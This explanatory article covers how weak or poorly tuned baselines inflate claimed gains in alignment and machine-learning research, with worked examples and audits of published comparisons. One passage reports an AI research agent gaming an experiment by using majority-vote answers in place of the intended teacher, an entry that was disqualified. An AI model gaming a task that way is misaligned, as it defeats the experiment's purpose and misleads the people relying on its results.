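# Choosing the strongest honest baseline when claiming a new alignment method

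## What is a baseline, and what does "our method works" claim?

In machine learning, a baseline is the method, or the untreated model, with which researchers compare a new method. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* adds that the baseline quantifies the minimum a new model must achieve to be useful. Researchers usually train a model with their new method, test it on data they held out for the final measurement, and compare its score with those of earlier methods. According to *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues' 2021 review of evaluation failures across the field, researchers usually judge a new method's merit by this comparison.

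Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. A team usually picks a failure it wants to reduce, such as lying under pressure or helping with a dangerous request, and measures it with a test that produces a score. If a method scores 72, that means little until the reader knows whether other approaches could have scored 70 or 75 on the same test.

### The methods that compete

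Most methods in alignment papers act on a large language model, a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and on the text it receives.

Prompting means writing instructions or worked examples into a model's input without changing its weights. This can help more than you might expect. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, recounts that examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, from 64.3% to 71.2% on a question-answering test.

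Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's weights. Developers collect example answers and train the model further until it tends to produce similar ones. Preference optimisation also changes the weights, but the model learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT teaches the model a specific response piece by piece, while preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

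PPO and DPO are two common algorithms for preference optimisation. With PPO, developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judgments, then use its scores on the language model's new answers to adjust the language model's weights. DPO uses no separate reward model and instead raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. When another AI model supplies the judgments instead of people, researchers call this AI feedback, or RLAIF. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes the common practice of running SFT before preference optimisation, so the "untreated" model in a preference paper may already have had substantial fine-tuning.

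The remaining methods come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. They use activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is false. It doesn't change the model. Steering means changing the model's output, which researchers can do by prompting, by fine-tuning, or by altering the activations directly. To alter the activations, they find a direction w associated with a concept and replace each activation h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. One simple way to find w is to average the activations over texts that contain the concept and subtract the average over texts that don't.

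A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature means something a person can name. Training an SAE requires no labelled examples, and the features are labelled afterwards. Researchers can then use a feature to detect a concept or to steer the model.

Methods can look so different that it is easy to miss when they compete. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs, probes and steering directions with prompting and fine-tuning on the same test, because a user who wants a model to write about a given concept could pick any of them.

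### What a method can be compared with

Suppose a team wants a chatbot to stick to a correct answer when the user disagrees with it. Researchers call the opposite tendency sycophancy. The test score is the percentage of held-out conversations in which the chatbot does so. The untreated model scores 50, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations raises the score to 70. The team's new method, which adds an extra term to the SFT training objective, raises it to 72.

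The untreated model is the easiest comparison, since it takes only one run of the test. This comparison shows whether the treatment has any effect, and a change from 50 to 72 plainly shows that it does.

A trivial method, one that uses no insight into the problem, shows how much a good score on the test means. If the user is wrong in every test conversation, a chatbot that contradicts everybody will score 100 without being any more truthful. For probes, the usual trivial method is a coin toss, which gets 0.5 on the AUC, a common measure from 0 to 1 of how well a classifier separates two classes. A probe at 0.55 has therefore achieved very little. Trivial methods also sometimes appear when nobody meant to test one. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's account of AI agents doing alignment experiments for the company, describes an agent that found that the most common answer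 to each maths problem was usually right. The agent told the model under training to pick that answer and ignored the teacher the model was supposed to learn from, and Anthropic disqualified the entry.

Anyone deciding what to use needs to know how a new method compares with the best existing one. In the example, that comparison appears to be 70 against 72, but only if no other existing method does better than SFT.

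In an ablation, researchers remove one part of the new method and run the rest to see whether that part produces the gain. If a method makes changes A, B and C to standard practice and its inventors test only the full package, nobody can tell which changes mattered. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda makes this point in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* and recommends removing the changes one at a time. In the sycophancy example, removing the extra term leaves plain SFT, so the ablation and the SFT baseline are the same experiment, provided the team tuned both with equal care.

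Finally, the ceiling shows how much there was to gain. It can be the top of the scale or the score of a model that had help the new method must do without. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for humans who will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Their ceiling was the same strong model trained on correct labels. It isn't a competing baseline, because the experiment simulates a future in which nobody can supply those labels.

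### Three claims inside "it works"

"Our method works" may mean that the method beats doing nothing. The untreated model is a sufficient baseline for that claim, provided a trivial method is also run to check that the test measures the right thing. The claim is modest but sometimes valuable, for example when nobody had managed to change the behaviour before.

Or the author may mean that the method beats the best existing method. A comparison with the untreated model can't support this, however large the gain. Nanda's guide distinguishes "method X works at all" from "method X is actually worth using in practice", and says a common mistake is to show that a technique gets decent results without testing whether it beats the plausible alternatives. Decent results support only the weaker claim. A user who only wants the better chatbot doesn't care why it wins, so the comparison is between the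 whole package and whatever was already available.

The third possible meaning is that the new ingredient caused the gain. Showing this requires an ablation with everything else held equal, and data and computing power are the hardest things to hold equal. *Ablations are really important* (2023), a machine learning researcher's blog post, calls these the two most important determinants of performance and treats any technique that changes either as suspect. Suppose the team used 10,000 example conversations for its new method and 5,000 for SFT. The two extra points might then come from the extra conversations, and the remedy is to run SFT on all 10,000. If two ingredients do the same job, removing either one alone may not lower the score, and a team that removes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

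A method that beats the best available alternative also beats doing nothing, because leaving the model alone is always an option. That is the only implication among these claims. Suppose a careful prompt, with no training, gets the chatbot to 75. The extra training term may still account for the whole rise from 70 to 72, and the ablation is still sound, but the method does worse than the prompt. Conversely, a package can beat every available alternative because of its larger dataset, even if the ingredient in its title contributes nothing.

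### The strongest honest baseline

A claim to beat existing methods needs a comparison with the strongest honest baseline. This is the best result a competent user could get from existing methods for the same purpose, with the same information and comparable effort, and without using the test data.

Which baseline is strongest depends partly on which methods are considered. The definition includes any method that serves the same purpose, even if it comes from a different family. If people would use a new SAE technique for steering, it has to be compared with prompting as well as older SAE techniques.

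A baseline's strength also depends on how well someone ran it. Most methods have settings that the experimenter must choose, such as how fast the model learns or how strongly to push along a steering direction, and a prompt has its wording. Nanda observes that a competitor can seem weak and then improve significantly once somebody tunes it properly, and that people naturally put more work into their own new technique than into a boring old one. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that most comparisons between methods appear in papers introducing one of them, and that the researchers are frequently much more familiar with their own method than with its competitors. A competitor's score in such a paper may therefore be well short of what the method can do. Still, the standard is what a competent user would achieve, so nobody has to find the best possible prompt.

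"Honest" also limits how strong a baseline can be, because one with more information than the method may be too strong for a fair comparison. If Burns and colleagues had treated their ceiling as a competitor, a method that did well with bad labels would have "lost" to one that had good labels, and we would have learned nothing about how to cope with bad labels.

A baseline may also use more computation than the new method. Even routine methods differ widely: Türkoğlu cites figures from OpenAI's InstructGPT project in which SFT took 4.9 units of computation and PPO took 60, about twelve times as much. A new method that uses about as much computation as SFT and performs slightly worse than PPO hasn't obviously failed. Authors can reasonably compare methods at equal computation or as people normally run them, but the results may differ, so readers need to know which comparison was made. Methods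 can also differ in how much work went into developing them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, compares the best of roughly 150 methods from AI agents with ideas from human researchers who had no chance to revise them after seeing results. The authors decline to call that a direct comparison.

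A baseline's settings may also have been chosen using the test itself. If an experimenter tries twenty settings on the test and reports the highest score, part of that score is luck. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues split their test instructions into halves, chose the steering strength on one half and measured performance on the other. Chen and colleagues barred their agents from using benchmark data in any form or training data from larger models, and gave every method one graphics processor for about half an hour. Such rules are fair only if they apply to both the baseline and the new method. The harm from repeatedly using the same test is less clear than textbooks suggest. Liao and colleagues report that a decade of reuse did surprisingly little damage on several popular classification benchmarks, though they add that other kinds of test may suffer more.

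### Measuring how much of the gap a method closes

Raw scores are hard to compare across tests, so researchers often report a fraction. Chen and colleagues use this one, which goes by the name of headroom closed:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A value of 1 means the method reached the optimum, 0 means it matched the baseline, and a negative value means it did worse than the baseline. In the study, the baseline is the untrained model and the optimum is the top of the scale.

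In the sycophancy example the answer depends heavily on which baseline goes into the formula.

| Method | Baseline | Calculation | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Untreated model, 50 | (70 − 50) / (100 − 50) | 40% |
| New method | Untreated model, 50 | (72 − 50) / (100 − 50) | 44% |
| New method | SFT, 70 | (72 − 70) / (100 − 70) | about 7% |

Both figures for the new method are correct. SFT and the new method together close 44% of the original gap, and most of that comes from SFT. For someone who already has SFT, adding the new method closes about 7% of the remaining gap. SFT leaves 60% of the original gap open, and the new method leaves about 93% of that, so about 56% remains (0.60 × 0.93). Reporting only the 44% in an abstract credits the new method with gains that came from SFT.

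The percentages also depend on the optimum. If some test conversations are so ambiguous that no system could score above 80, the same scores mean the method closes 73% of the gap to the optimum from the untreated model and 20% from SFT. If the test has only 500 conversations, each score has a sampling error of about two points, so the lead over SFT could easily be noise, whatever the percentage.

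Burns and colleagues had earlier defined a fraction of the same form for their own experiment, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the score of the weak teacher, "weak-to-strong" is the score of the strong model that learned from it, and "strong ceiling" is the score of the strong model after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0.5 means the weak-to-strong score is halfway between the weak score and the strong ceiling.

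The formula becomes unreliable when that distance is small. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one weak teacher scored 11.6% on a set of maths problems and the strong ceiling was 12.6%, so a change of a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy moves the PGR by 0.1. On a commonsense test, the same teacher scored 89.4% and the supposed ceiling was only 89.1%. A student that scored 89.7% would get a PGR of −1 even though it beat its teacher, and the authors call the measure invalid in such cases.

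PGR has the same deeper limit as the 44%, because it measures from the weak teacher, which may not be the best alternative. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second ratio, which compares the student with a strong model after ordinary SFT on the few correct labels that exist. A student can lose this comparison even with a respectable PGR. When it does, plain SFT is the better choice, according to the paper, and also takes less computation. Whether the loss matters depends on the situation the experiment represents. A developer who has a few hundred correct labels today should include that SFT model in the strongest honest baseline, while a researcher studying problems that no human can label should leave it out.

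## How does a weak baseline create an apparent improvement?

A reported gain is the new method's score minus the score of whatever the team compared it with. Adding and subtracting the score of the strongest honest baseline splits the gain into two parts:

reported gain = (new method − strongest baseline) + (strongest baseline − baseline used)

Only the first part is progress, because it measures how much the new method adds to what people could already do. The second part, the baseline's shortfall, would be just as large if the new method had achieved nothing.

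In the sycophancy example, suppose the careful prompt is the strongest honest baseline. The new method scores 72, three points below it, but most of the available comparisons don't show this.

| Baseline used | Reported gain | Progress | Baseline's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model, 50 | +22 | −3 | +25 |
| SFT, 70 | +2 | −3 | +5 |
| Prompt, 75 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

A team that never tried the prompt could truthfully report an improvement of 22 points, or of 2.

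Real methods can lose to simple ones in the same way. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, examined methods that use language models to classify documents in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. On one Amazon dataset, the best such method in an earlier paper averaged 52.3% accuracy. Podstawski ignored the network, ran logistic regression (a decades-old classifier) on weighted word counts from the same texts, and got 55.2%. Several other methods in that field did outperform simple baselines.

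### How baselines end up weak

The most obvious way is to leave out the best rival. Suppose a team invents a probe for detecting lies and compares it only with older probes. The new probe has an AUC of 0.85, and the best old one has 0.80. If another language model could reach 0.90 by reading the conversation, the team would report a gain of 0.05 even though its probe is 0.05 worse than that model. The team may not have considered the model a competitor because it isn't a probe.

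A team can also choose the right baseline but tune it badly. Suppose SFT scores 66 at its default learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step, and 70 at a better one. A carefully tuned new method that scores 69 will appear to be a three-point improvement over the default SFT run, even though it scores one point below well-tuned SFT.

This has happened with optimizers, the algorithms that compute those training steps. AdamW is the standard one, and inventors of alternatives often claim to train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined a training recipe that many of these inventors had used for their AdamW baseline. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. If tuning could have doubled the baseline's speed, an optimizer that is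 really 1.1 times as fast as AdamW would look 2.2 times as fast. Once Wen and colleagues had tuned AdamW and ten alternatives, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size they tried, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods use the same settings. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer AdamW worked best with a weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) of about 0.1, while another optimizer, Lion, needed about 0.6, so any shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage. As *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) points out, the disadvantaged method can be the new one. Some gains also remain after careful tuning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) adopts the earlier study's baseline setup and reports that a newer optimizer, MuonH, keeps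 a 20–30% speedup over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and that its lead grows with longer training.

Copying a baseline's score from an old paper takes less work than rerunning the method, but the old score may come from a different version of the model or the test. Say a team copies a score of 66 for SFT from a paper that used last year's chatbot, while SFT on this year's chatbot would score 70. A new method that scores 69 would appear to beat SFT, even though it does worse on the same chatbot. Podstawski found that all 32 baseline scores in one part of a 2026 paper's results matched those in an earlier paper, and found no statement that the numbers came from there. Podstawski also found two papers that reported 94.23% and 81.76% for the same method on the same split of the same data, probably with different configurations. A new method that scores 88% would appear about six points better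 or worse than that baseline, depending on which score its developers copied.

Rerunning a baseline can also produce a score that is too low. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that claimed to improve reasoning through reinforcement learning. Those papers gave the models scores before this training that were well below what others had already measured.

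The new method may also get better data or a stronger teacher than the baseline. Suppose a team trains its method on answers from a strong model and scores 76, while its SFT baseline, trained on answers from a much weaker model, scores 70. If SFT on the strong model's answers would score 77, the better teacher accounts for more than the whole gain, and the new method lowers the score by one point. Some research on AI feedback had this problem. In this example, the strongest honest baseline is the SFT model that scores 77.

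Extra computation at test time can also create an apparent improvement. Suppose a new method writes eight drafts of each reply and returns the one that a checking model rates highest. It scores 78, while an SFT model that answers once scores 70. With eight drafts and the same checker, the SFT model scores 77, so the new method accounts for only one point of the eight-point gain. A user who can't run eight drafts might reasonably care about a different comparison, but then the new method should get only one draft as well.

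Finally, a team may compare methods at different operating points. Many methods have a setting that trades one kind of error for another. A new lie detector might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 10% of honest answers, and an old one might catch 80% while wrongly flagging 2%. If you lower the old detector's threshold until it also flags 10% of honest answers, it might catch 93%. The new detector's reported ten-point lead would then become a three-point deficit. A method's lead can also depend on when you measure it. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, so a comparison halfway through may favor the one that ends up worse.

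### What unequal tuning does to equal methods

Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods look clearly better. Suppose that, for both methods, randomly chosen settings give normally distributed scores with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 2 points. A team tries 5 settings for the baseline and 50 for its own method, and keeps the best of each.

The expected best of n scores exceeds the mean by σ times this integral, a special case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022):

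n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the probability density of one standard normal draw at x, and Φ(x)^(n−1) is the probability that the other n − 1 draws all fall below x. The factor n appears because any of the draws could be the largest. You generally need a computer to evaluate the integral, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a close approximation, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4.

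The expected best score is about 1.16σ above the mean with 5 settings and 2.25σ above it with 50. The baseline, tuned over 5 settings, therefore has an expected best of 67.3, and the new method, tuned over 50, has an expected best of 69.5. The new method appears 2.2 points (1.1σ) better, although neither method is better.

The new method will also win most of the time. If all 55 scores are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each has the same chance of being the highest. The new method, which has 50 of the scores, therefore wins with probability 50/55, or about 91%, whether or not the distribution is normal.

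The first few trials matter most. Going from 1 setting to 5 raises the expected best by 1.16σ, slightly more than going from 5 to 50, and even 500 settings raise it to only about 3.0σ. A baseline run only once is at the greatest disadvantage, at least if its settings are no better than a random draw. The defaults of a popular method may be much better than that, because many people have spent years improving them.

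A held-out test doesn't remove this kind of advantage, because settings that are truly better also improve results on new data. The team mistakenly credits the method with an improvement that the baseline would also have gained from 45 more trials.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to make tuning effort visible. They want researchers to report the score they would expect from the best of n trials, for every n up to the number they actually ran. If the researchers picked their settings at random, they can estimate this from the trials they already have:

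E[best of n] = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n)

The sum runs over the different scores v that the trials produced. P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and P(V < v) is the share that scored less than v. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n of them are, so the formula raises each share to the power n. Subtracting the second term leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v.

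Suppose two invented methods each have five trials. The steady method scores 66, 67, 68, 69 and 70, while the other, which is more sensitive to its settings, scores 50, 58, 66, 70 and 74. If we draw two of the sensitive method's scores at random with replacement (n = 2), the better score is 74 with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, 70 with probability 0.8² − 0.6² = 0.28, and so on down the list. Weighting each score by its probability gives an expected better score of 68.4.

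| Trials, n | Steady, Dodge formula | Fussy, Dodge formula | Steady, corrected | Fussy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0 | 63.6 | 68.0 | 63.6 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 68.4 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| 3 | 69.2 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 69.6 | 72.3 | 70.0 | 74.0 |

The steady method is better with one trial, and the fussy method is better with three or more. If a team gave each method five trials and reported only the best scores, 70 for the steady method and 74 for the fussy one, a reader who can run only one trial wouldn't see that the steady method is the better choice.

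Tang, Lee and colleagues proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that the Dodge formula gives estimates that are too low on average whenever n is above 1 and the scores vary. The formula in effect draws trials with replacement, so it can draw the same mediocre trial twice. The corrected columns use their method, which averages the best score over every set of n different trials. At n = 2 the correction changes the winner in the table. Five trials are too few to be confident about either answer, and *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides a method for drawing confidence bands around such curves.

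Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with real models. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a small neural network on a task that sorts film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and the network did with more. Even "the same number of trials" is an ambiguous standard, because one training run took about 1.6 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network. Ten trials of the network therefore took about as long as 250 of logistic regression.

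A comparison can be useful even when the tuning budgets are unequal. As Dodge and colleagues point out, if the method with the smaller budget wins, tuning it more wouldn't change the conclusion. But a win for the method with the larger budget could be due to the method, the budget or both. Readers need to know the budgets to apply this rule, and only 10% of the fifty language-processing papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 conference reported the number of trials.

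### The best of many noisy runs

Tuning can find settings that are truly better, but it also finds settings that scored well by luck. A measured score is the true score plus an error, which depends on things like which questions happened to be in the test. When a team runs many versions and reports the highest score, that score tends to be higher than the version's true score.

Suppose 20 versions of a method all have a true score of 70, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 will be about 73.7 on average. If the team compares that score with a single run of an equally good baseline, the method will appear about 3.7 points better on average.

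Choosing the better of even two runs can create an apparent improvement. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers to the same prompt. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the difference was statistically unremarkable. But a company that could test both copies in private and publish only the higher score would have ranked four places above where the lower score would have put it.

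A fresh held-out test removes this effect because the chosen version's new score has a new error. That error did not affect the choice, so it averages zero, and the winner's expected score in the invented example falls from 73.7 to 70. The test stops being fresh if the team sees the new score, adjusts the method and tests again, because the team is then selecting on the new questions too.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much reported scores can rise when the same questions are used to choose a prompt and to score it. They used automatic search to shortlist prompts for each of eleven language models, then compared ways of reporting the results on maths and law questions. When they scored every prompt on all the evaluation questions and reported the highest score, it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending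 on the subject and the search method. Some of that excess isn't error, because the reference value describes a rule that spreads its choice over several prompts instead of always taking the top one. For a cleaner comparison, picking the best prompt on one part of the questions and scoring it on the rest gave scores 0.2 to 1.8 points lower on average than reporting the highest score on all of them.

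Choosing settings by their accuracy on the test set may inflate results only slightly. Podstawski found that the released code for one method did this, then applied the same procedure to three simpler models. It raised their accuracy by only 0.3 points on average and never by more than 0.91. An increase that small could account for a half-point lead, but it would explain little of a ten-point lead.

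### A true gain with the wrong explanation

A team can also measure the size of a gain correctly but credit it to the wrong cause, which makes the work seem more novel than it is.

Suppose the sycophancy team combines its extra training term with SFT and the careful prompt, and the package scores 80. Nobody had reported a score above 75, so users are better off. But SFT and the prompt, which are both old, together score 80 without the extra term, so the term contributes nothing. If a competent user would have tried that combination anyway, the strongest honest baseline was already 80, and the team has also exaggerated the gain. If the combination wasn't obvious, the team has a useful result, but it's about combining SFT with prompting.

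Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, call this pattern a failure to identify the sources of empirical gains. They complain that researchers too often propose many changes at once without proper ablations, when sometimes only one change is responsible for the gain. The extra changes make it look as though the researchers did more work than necessary, when they actually skipped the ablations needed to identify which change mattered. Readers may also believe that they need every change.

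Lipton and Steinhardt's main example concerns an earlier generation of language models. Researchers had attributed a series of published improvements to complicated new network designs. Melis and colleagues compared the designs on an equal footing and showed that the gains came from better tuning. The plain LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that the field might have learned more from the details of the tuning than from the new designs.

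More recently, *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) reported a similar finding. Once AdamW was tuned as carefully as the alternatives, none of them beat it on two of the four tasks. The winners' margins were tiny on the third task and substantial only on the fourth.

If the gain is inflated, a user who adopts the package gets less than the paper promised. If only the explanation is wrong, the user gets the full benefit, but other researchers may spend months applying the useless ingredient to new problems. Ablations are the usual way to catch a wrong explanation, though Lipton and Steinhardt concede that they can require too much computation and are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

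### How honest researchers get these results

This can happen without anyone cheating. A researcher's new method might score 64 on its first run, against 68 for the baseline. She suspects a bug, finds one, and the score rises to 67. She then adjusts the learning rate, reaches 70 and writes the paper. Each step is sensible, but if the baseline had scored 64 on its first run, she would probably have taken that as evidence that her idea worked, and nobody would have looked for bugs in the baseline.

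She also favoured the new method by stopping once it had passed the baseline. If the two methods are equally good and she compares up to nine independent runs of her own with a single baseline run, at least one of hers will score better 90% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for 50 settings against 5.

A bug that lowers a baseline's score can go unnoticed, even in published work, if the score seems plausible. Podstawski describes released code for an experiment on Cora, a standard network of scientific papers. The code took the papers' texts from one file and their subject labels from another that listed the papers in a different order, so most texts had the wrong label. The researchers had reported that models using only the text reached about 29% accuracy, and concluded that the links between papers were enough for this dataset. When Podstawski rebuilt the loading step, a simple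 text classifier scored 29.1% with the mismatched labels and 80.9% with the correct ones. Podstawski couldn't establish whether this code had produced the published figures.

Researchers also make many choices that have no single right answer. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) revisited a comparison of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival on 18 cancer datasets. They varied which datasets to include, which of two performance measures to use, how to fill in missing results and how to combine scores across datasets. The options were all defensible, but the ranking of the methods changed with them. Someone who makes such choices after seeing the results can easily pick those that favour the new method and justify each one. Nießl and colleagues think very few researchers intend to cheat, but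 they warn that even people who set out to be neutral can choose this way subconsciously.

Researchers also have an incentive to leave baselines weak. Trosten, in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, argues that beating every competitor on the standard tests practically guarantees publication, and that reviewers often reject simple methods for lack of novelty even when they work as well as complicated ones. A researcher who spends another week improving the baseline therefore risks erasing the improvement that would get the paper published. Trosten also accepts that many researchers lack the time and computing power for repeated training runs, and therefore wants institutions, publishers and reviewers to share responsibility for fixing the problem.

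## How common are weak baselines in machine learning, and how much do they matter?

A reader usually can't tell from a results table whether a baseline is weak or strong, because either one appears as a single number. Someone has to go back through a field's papers and check what else they could have compared with. Several teams have done this, and most found serious problems, though some of their numbers are weaker evidence than they seem.

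### A count from fluid physics

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the partial differential equations of fluid flow and related systems. These equations describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change across space and time. Engineers can rarely solve them exactly, so they use numerical solvers that approximate the answer on a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. In these papers, researchers typically train a neural network on a standard solver's output and claim that the network produces a good enough answer much faster.

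McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison, the first being that the methods must have equal accuracy or equal runtime. Many teams instead timed their network against the very accurate solver that had produced its training data. Suppose that solver takes 100 seconds with 0.1% error, while the network takes 1 second with 5% error. The network looks 100 times as fast, but the same solver on a coarser grid might reach 5% error in half a second. McGreivy and Hakim point out that this kind of comparison could make a method look orders of magnitude faster than itself, since the same method can be run at different accuracies.

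The second rule is that the baseline must be an efficient solver for the equation in question. A good solver can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one, and choosing a good one takes expertise that machine learning researchers often lack.

The review found 82 papers, available by April 2023, that compared a machine learning method's speed with a standard solver's. Of these, 76 claimed that the machine learning method did better, and 60 of the 76 (79%) broke at least one rule for fair comparison. Twenty-five of the 60 used an inefficient solver for comparison, and the other 35 broke the rule about equal accuracy or runtime. Of the remaining 16 papers, two were doubtful and 14 made a fair comparison. McGreivy and Hakim didn't count a paper as breaking a rule when they were unsure, so borderline cases probably didn't inflate the count.

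The 14 papers with fair comparisons tended to claim smaller improvements, as you'd expect if a baseline's shortfall adds directly to the reported gain.

A paper that breaks a rule has poor evidence for its claim, but the claim may still be true. To see how much the baselines mattered, McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. Here are four of the ten.

| Problem | Reported result for the network | Result against a stronger solver |
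|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional fluid flow | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| One-dimensional advection (transport by a flow) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Two-dimensional Poisson equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The stronger solver beat the new method in seven of the ten cases. In nine, it was at least a hundred times as fast as the solver in the original paper. Of the three methods it didn't beat, two were still seven times as fast as the stronger solver, a useful gain but far less than the thousandfold one originally reported. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so you can't conclude that seven in ten of the 76 claims are false.

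They also looked for signs that researchers leave out bad results. In a random sample of papers from the field, 232 abstracts mentioned good or bad experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones.

McGreivy and Hakim's other main piece of evidence is weaker than it first appears. They took 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which researchers already know are slower than standard solvers at this task. Only 5 of the 60 abstracts compared the technique's speed with a standard solver's, while 61 of the 76 papers that claimed a win did so in the abstract. They infer that authors report speed when it makes their method look good.

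But those 76 papers had qualified for the review by reporting a speed comparison, and the 60 hadn't. Only 7 of the 60 compared speeds anywhere in the text, and 5 of those 7 did so in the abstract, which is close to the proportion among the winners. The difference is that most papers on the slower technique never reported its speed. Their authors may have wanted to hide it, or they may have thought that everyone knew. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias but no proof.

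### What happened when auditors tuned the old methods

In other fields, auditors have rerun old and new methods under one protocol. This measures the baseline's shortfall directly, provided the auditors tune all the methods equally well.

An early example is *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017), the study behind Lipton and Steinhardt's point about the LSTM. The LSTM predates the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. The study compared the LSTM with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and one found by automated search (NAS). An automatic tuner chose settings for each, and needed about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. The scores below are perplexities on a standard collection of news text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower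 is better. All the models have 24 to 28 million weights.

| Design | Best earlier score | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

In the earlier papers, the newer designs beat the LSTM by 3.6 and 5.0 points. After tuning, the LSTM beat them by 3.9 and 1.4 points, and Melis and colleagues estimate that a gap of 1.0 is reliable in this setting. The LSTM gained far more from tuning than the newer designs did, probably because their inventors had already tuned them well, though Melis and colleagues can't rule out that their own setup favoured the LSTM. On another test, predicting text one character at a time, the LSTM and the highway network performed almost equally well.

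*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found something similar in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that people can search by picture. Many papers had claimed more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006 that pulls matching pairs of images together and pushes other pairs apart. Musgrave and colleagues reran the contrastive loss alongside 13 other methods from 2006 to 2019. They tuned each method for 50 rounds without using the test images, then trained it ten times with the best settings.

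The contrastive loss ranked a correct match first for 68.1% of test images of birds, and none of the newer methods did better. On cars, the best newer method scored 85.5%, compared with 81.8% for the contrastive loss, and on products for sale it scored 76.2%, compared with 73.1%. So in 13 years, accuracy had improved by three or four points on two of the three tests.

Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper. Its code used only N/2 pairs from each batch of N images, which would be 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. Most later papers cited the low scores instead of running the method, so one poor implementation made many new methods look good.

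Some new methods also started from a stronger pretrained network. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50, while its competitors had used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scores 48.7% on the bird dataset and GoogleNet scores 41.1%, so a team could gain more than seven percentage points just by switching networks.

Testing every method under one protocol can also be unfair to a method that needs different conditions. FastAP, a 2019 method, was among the worst in the main experiments, which used batches of 32 images. With batches of 256, it performed about as well as the rest on the bird images.

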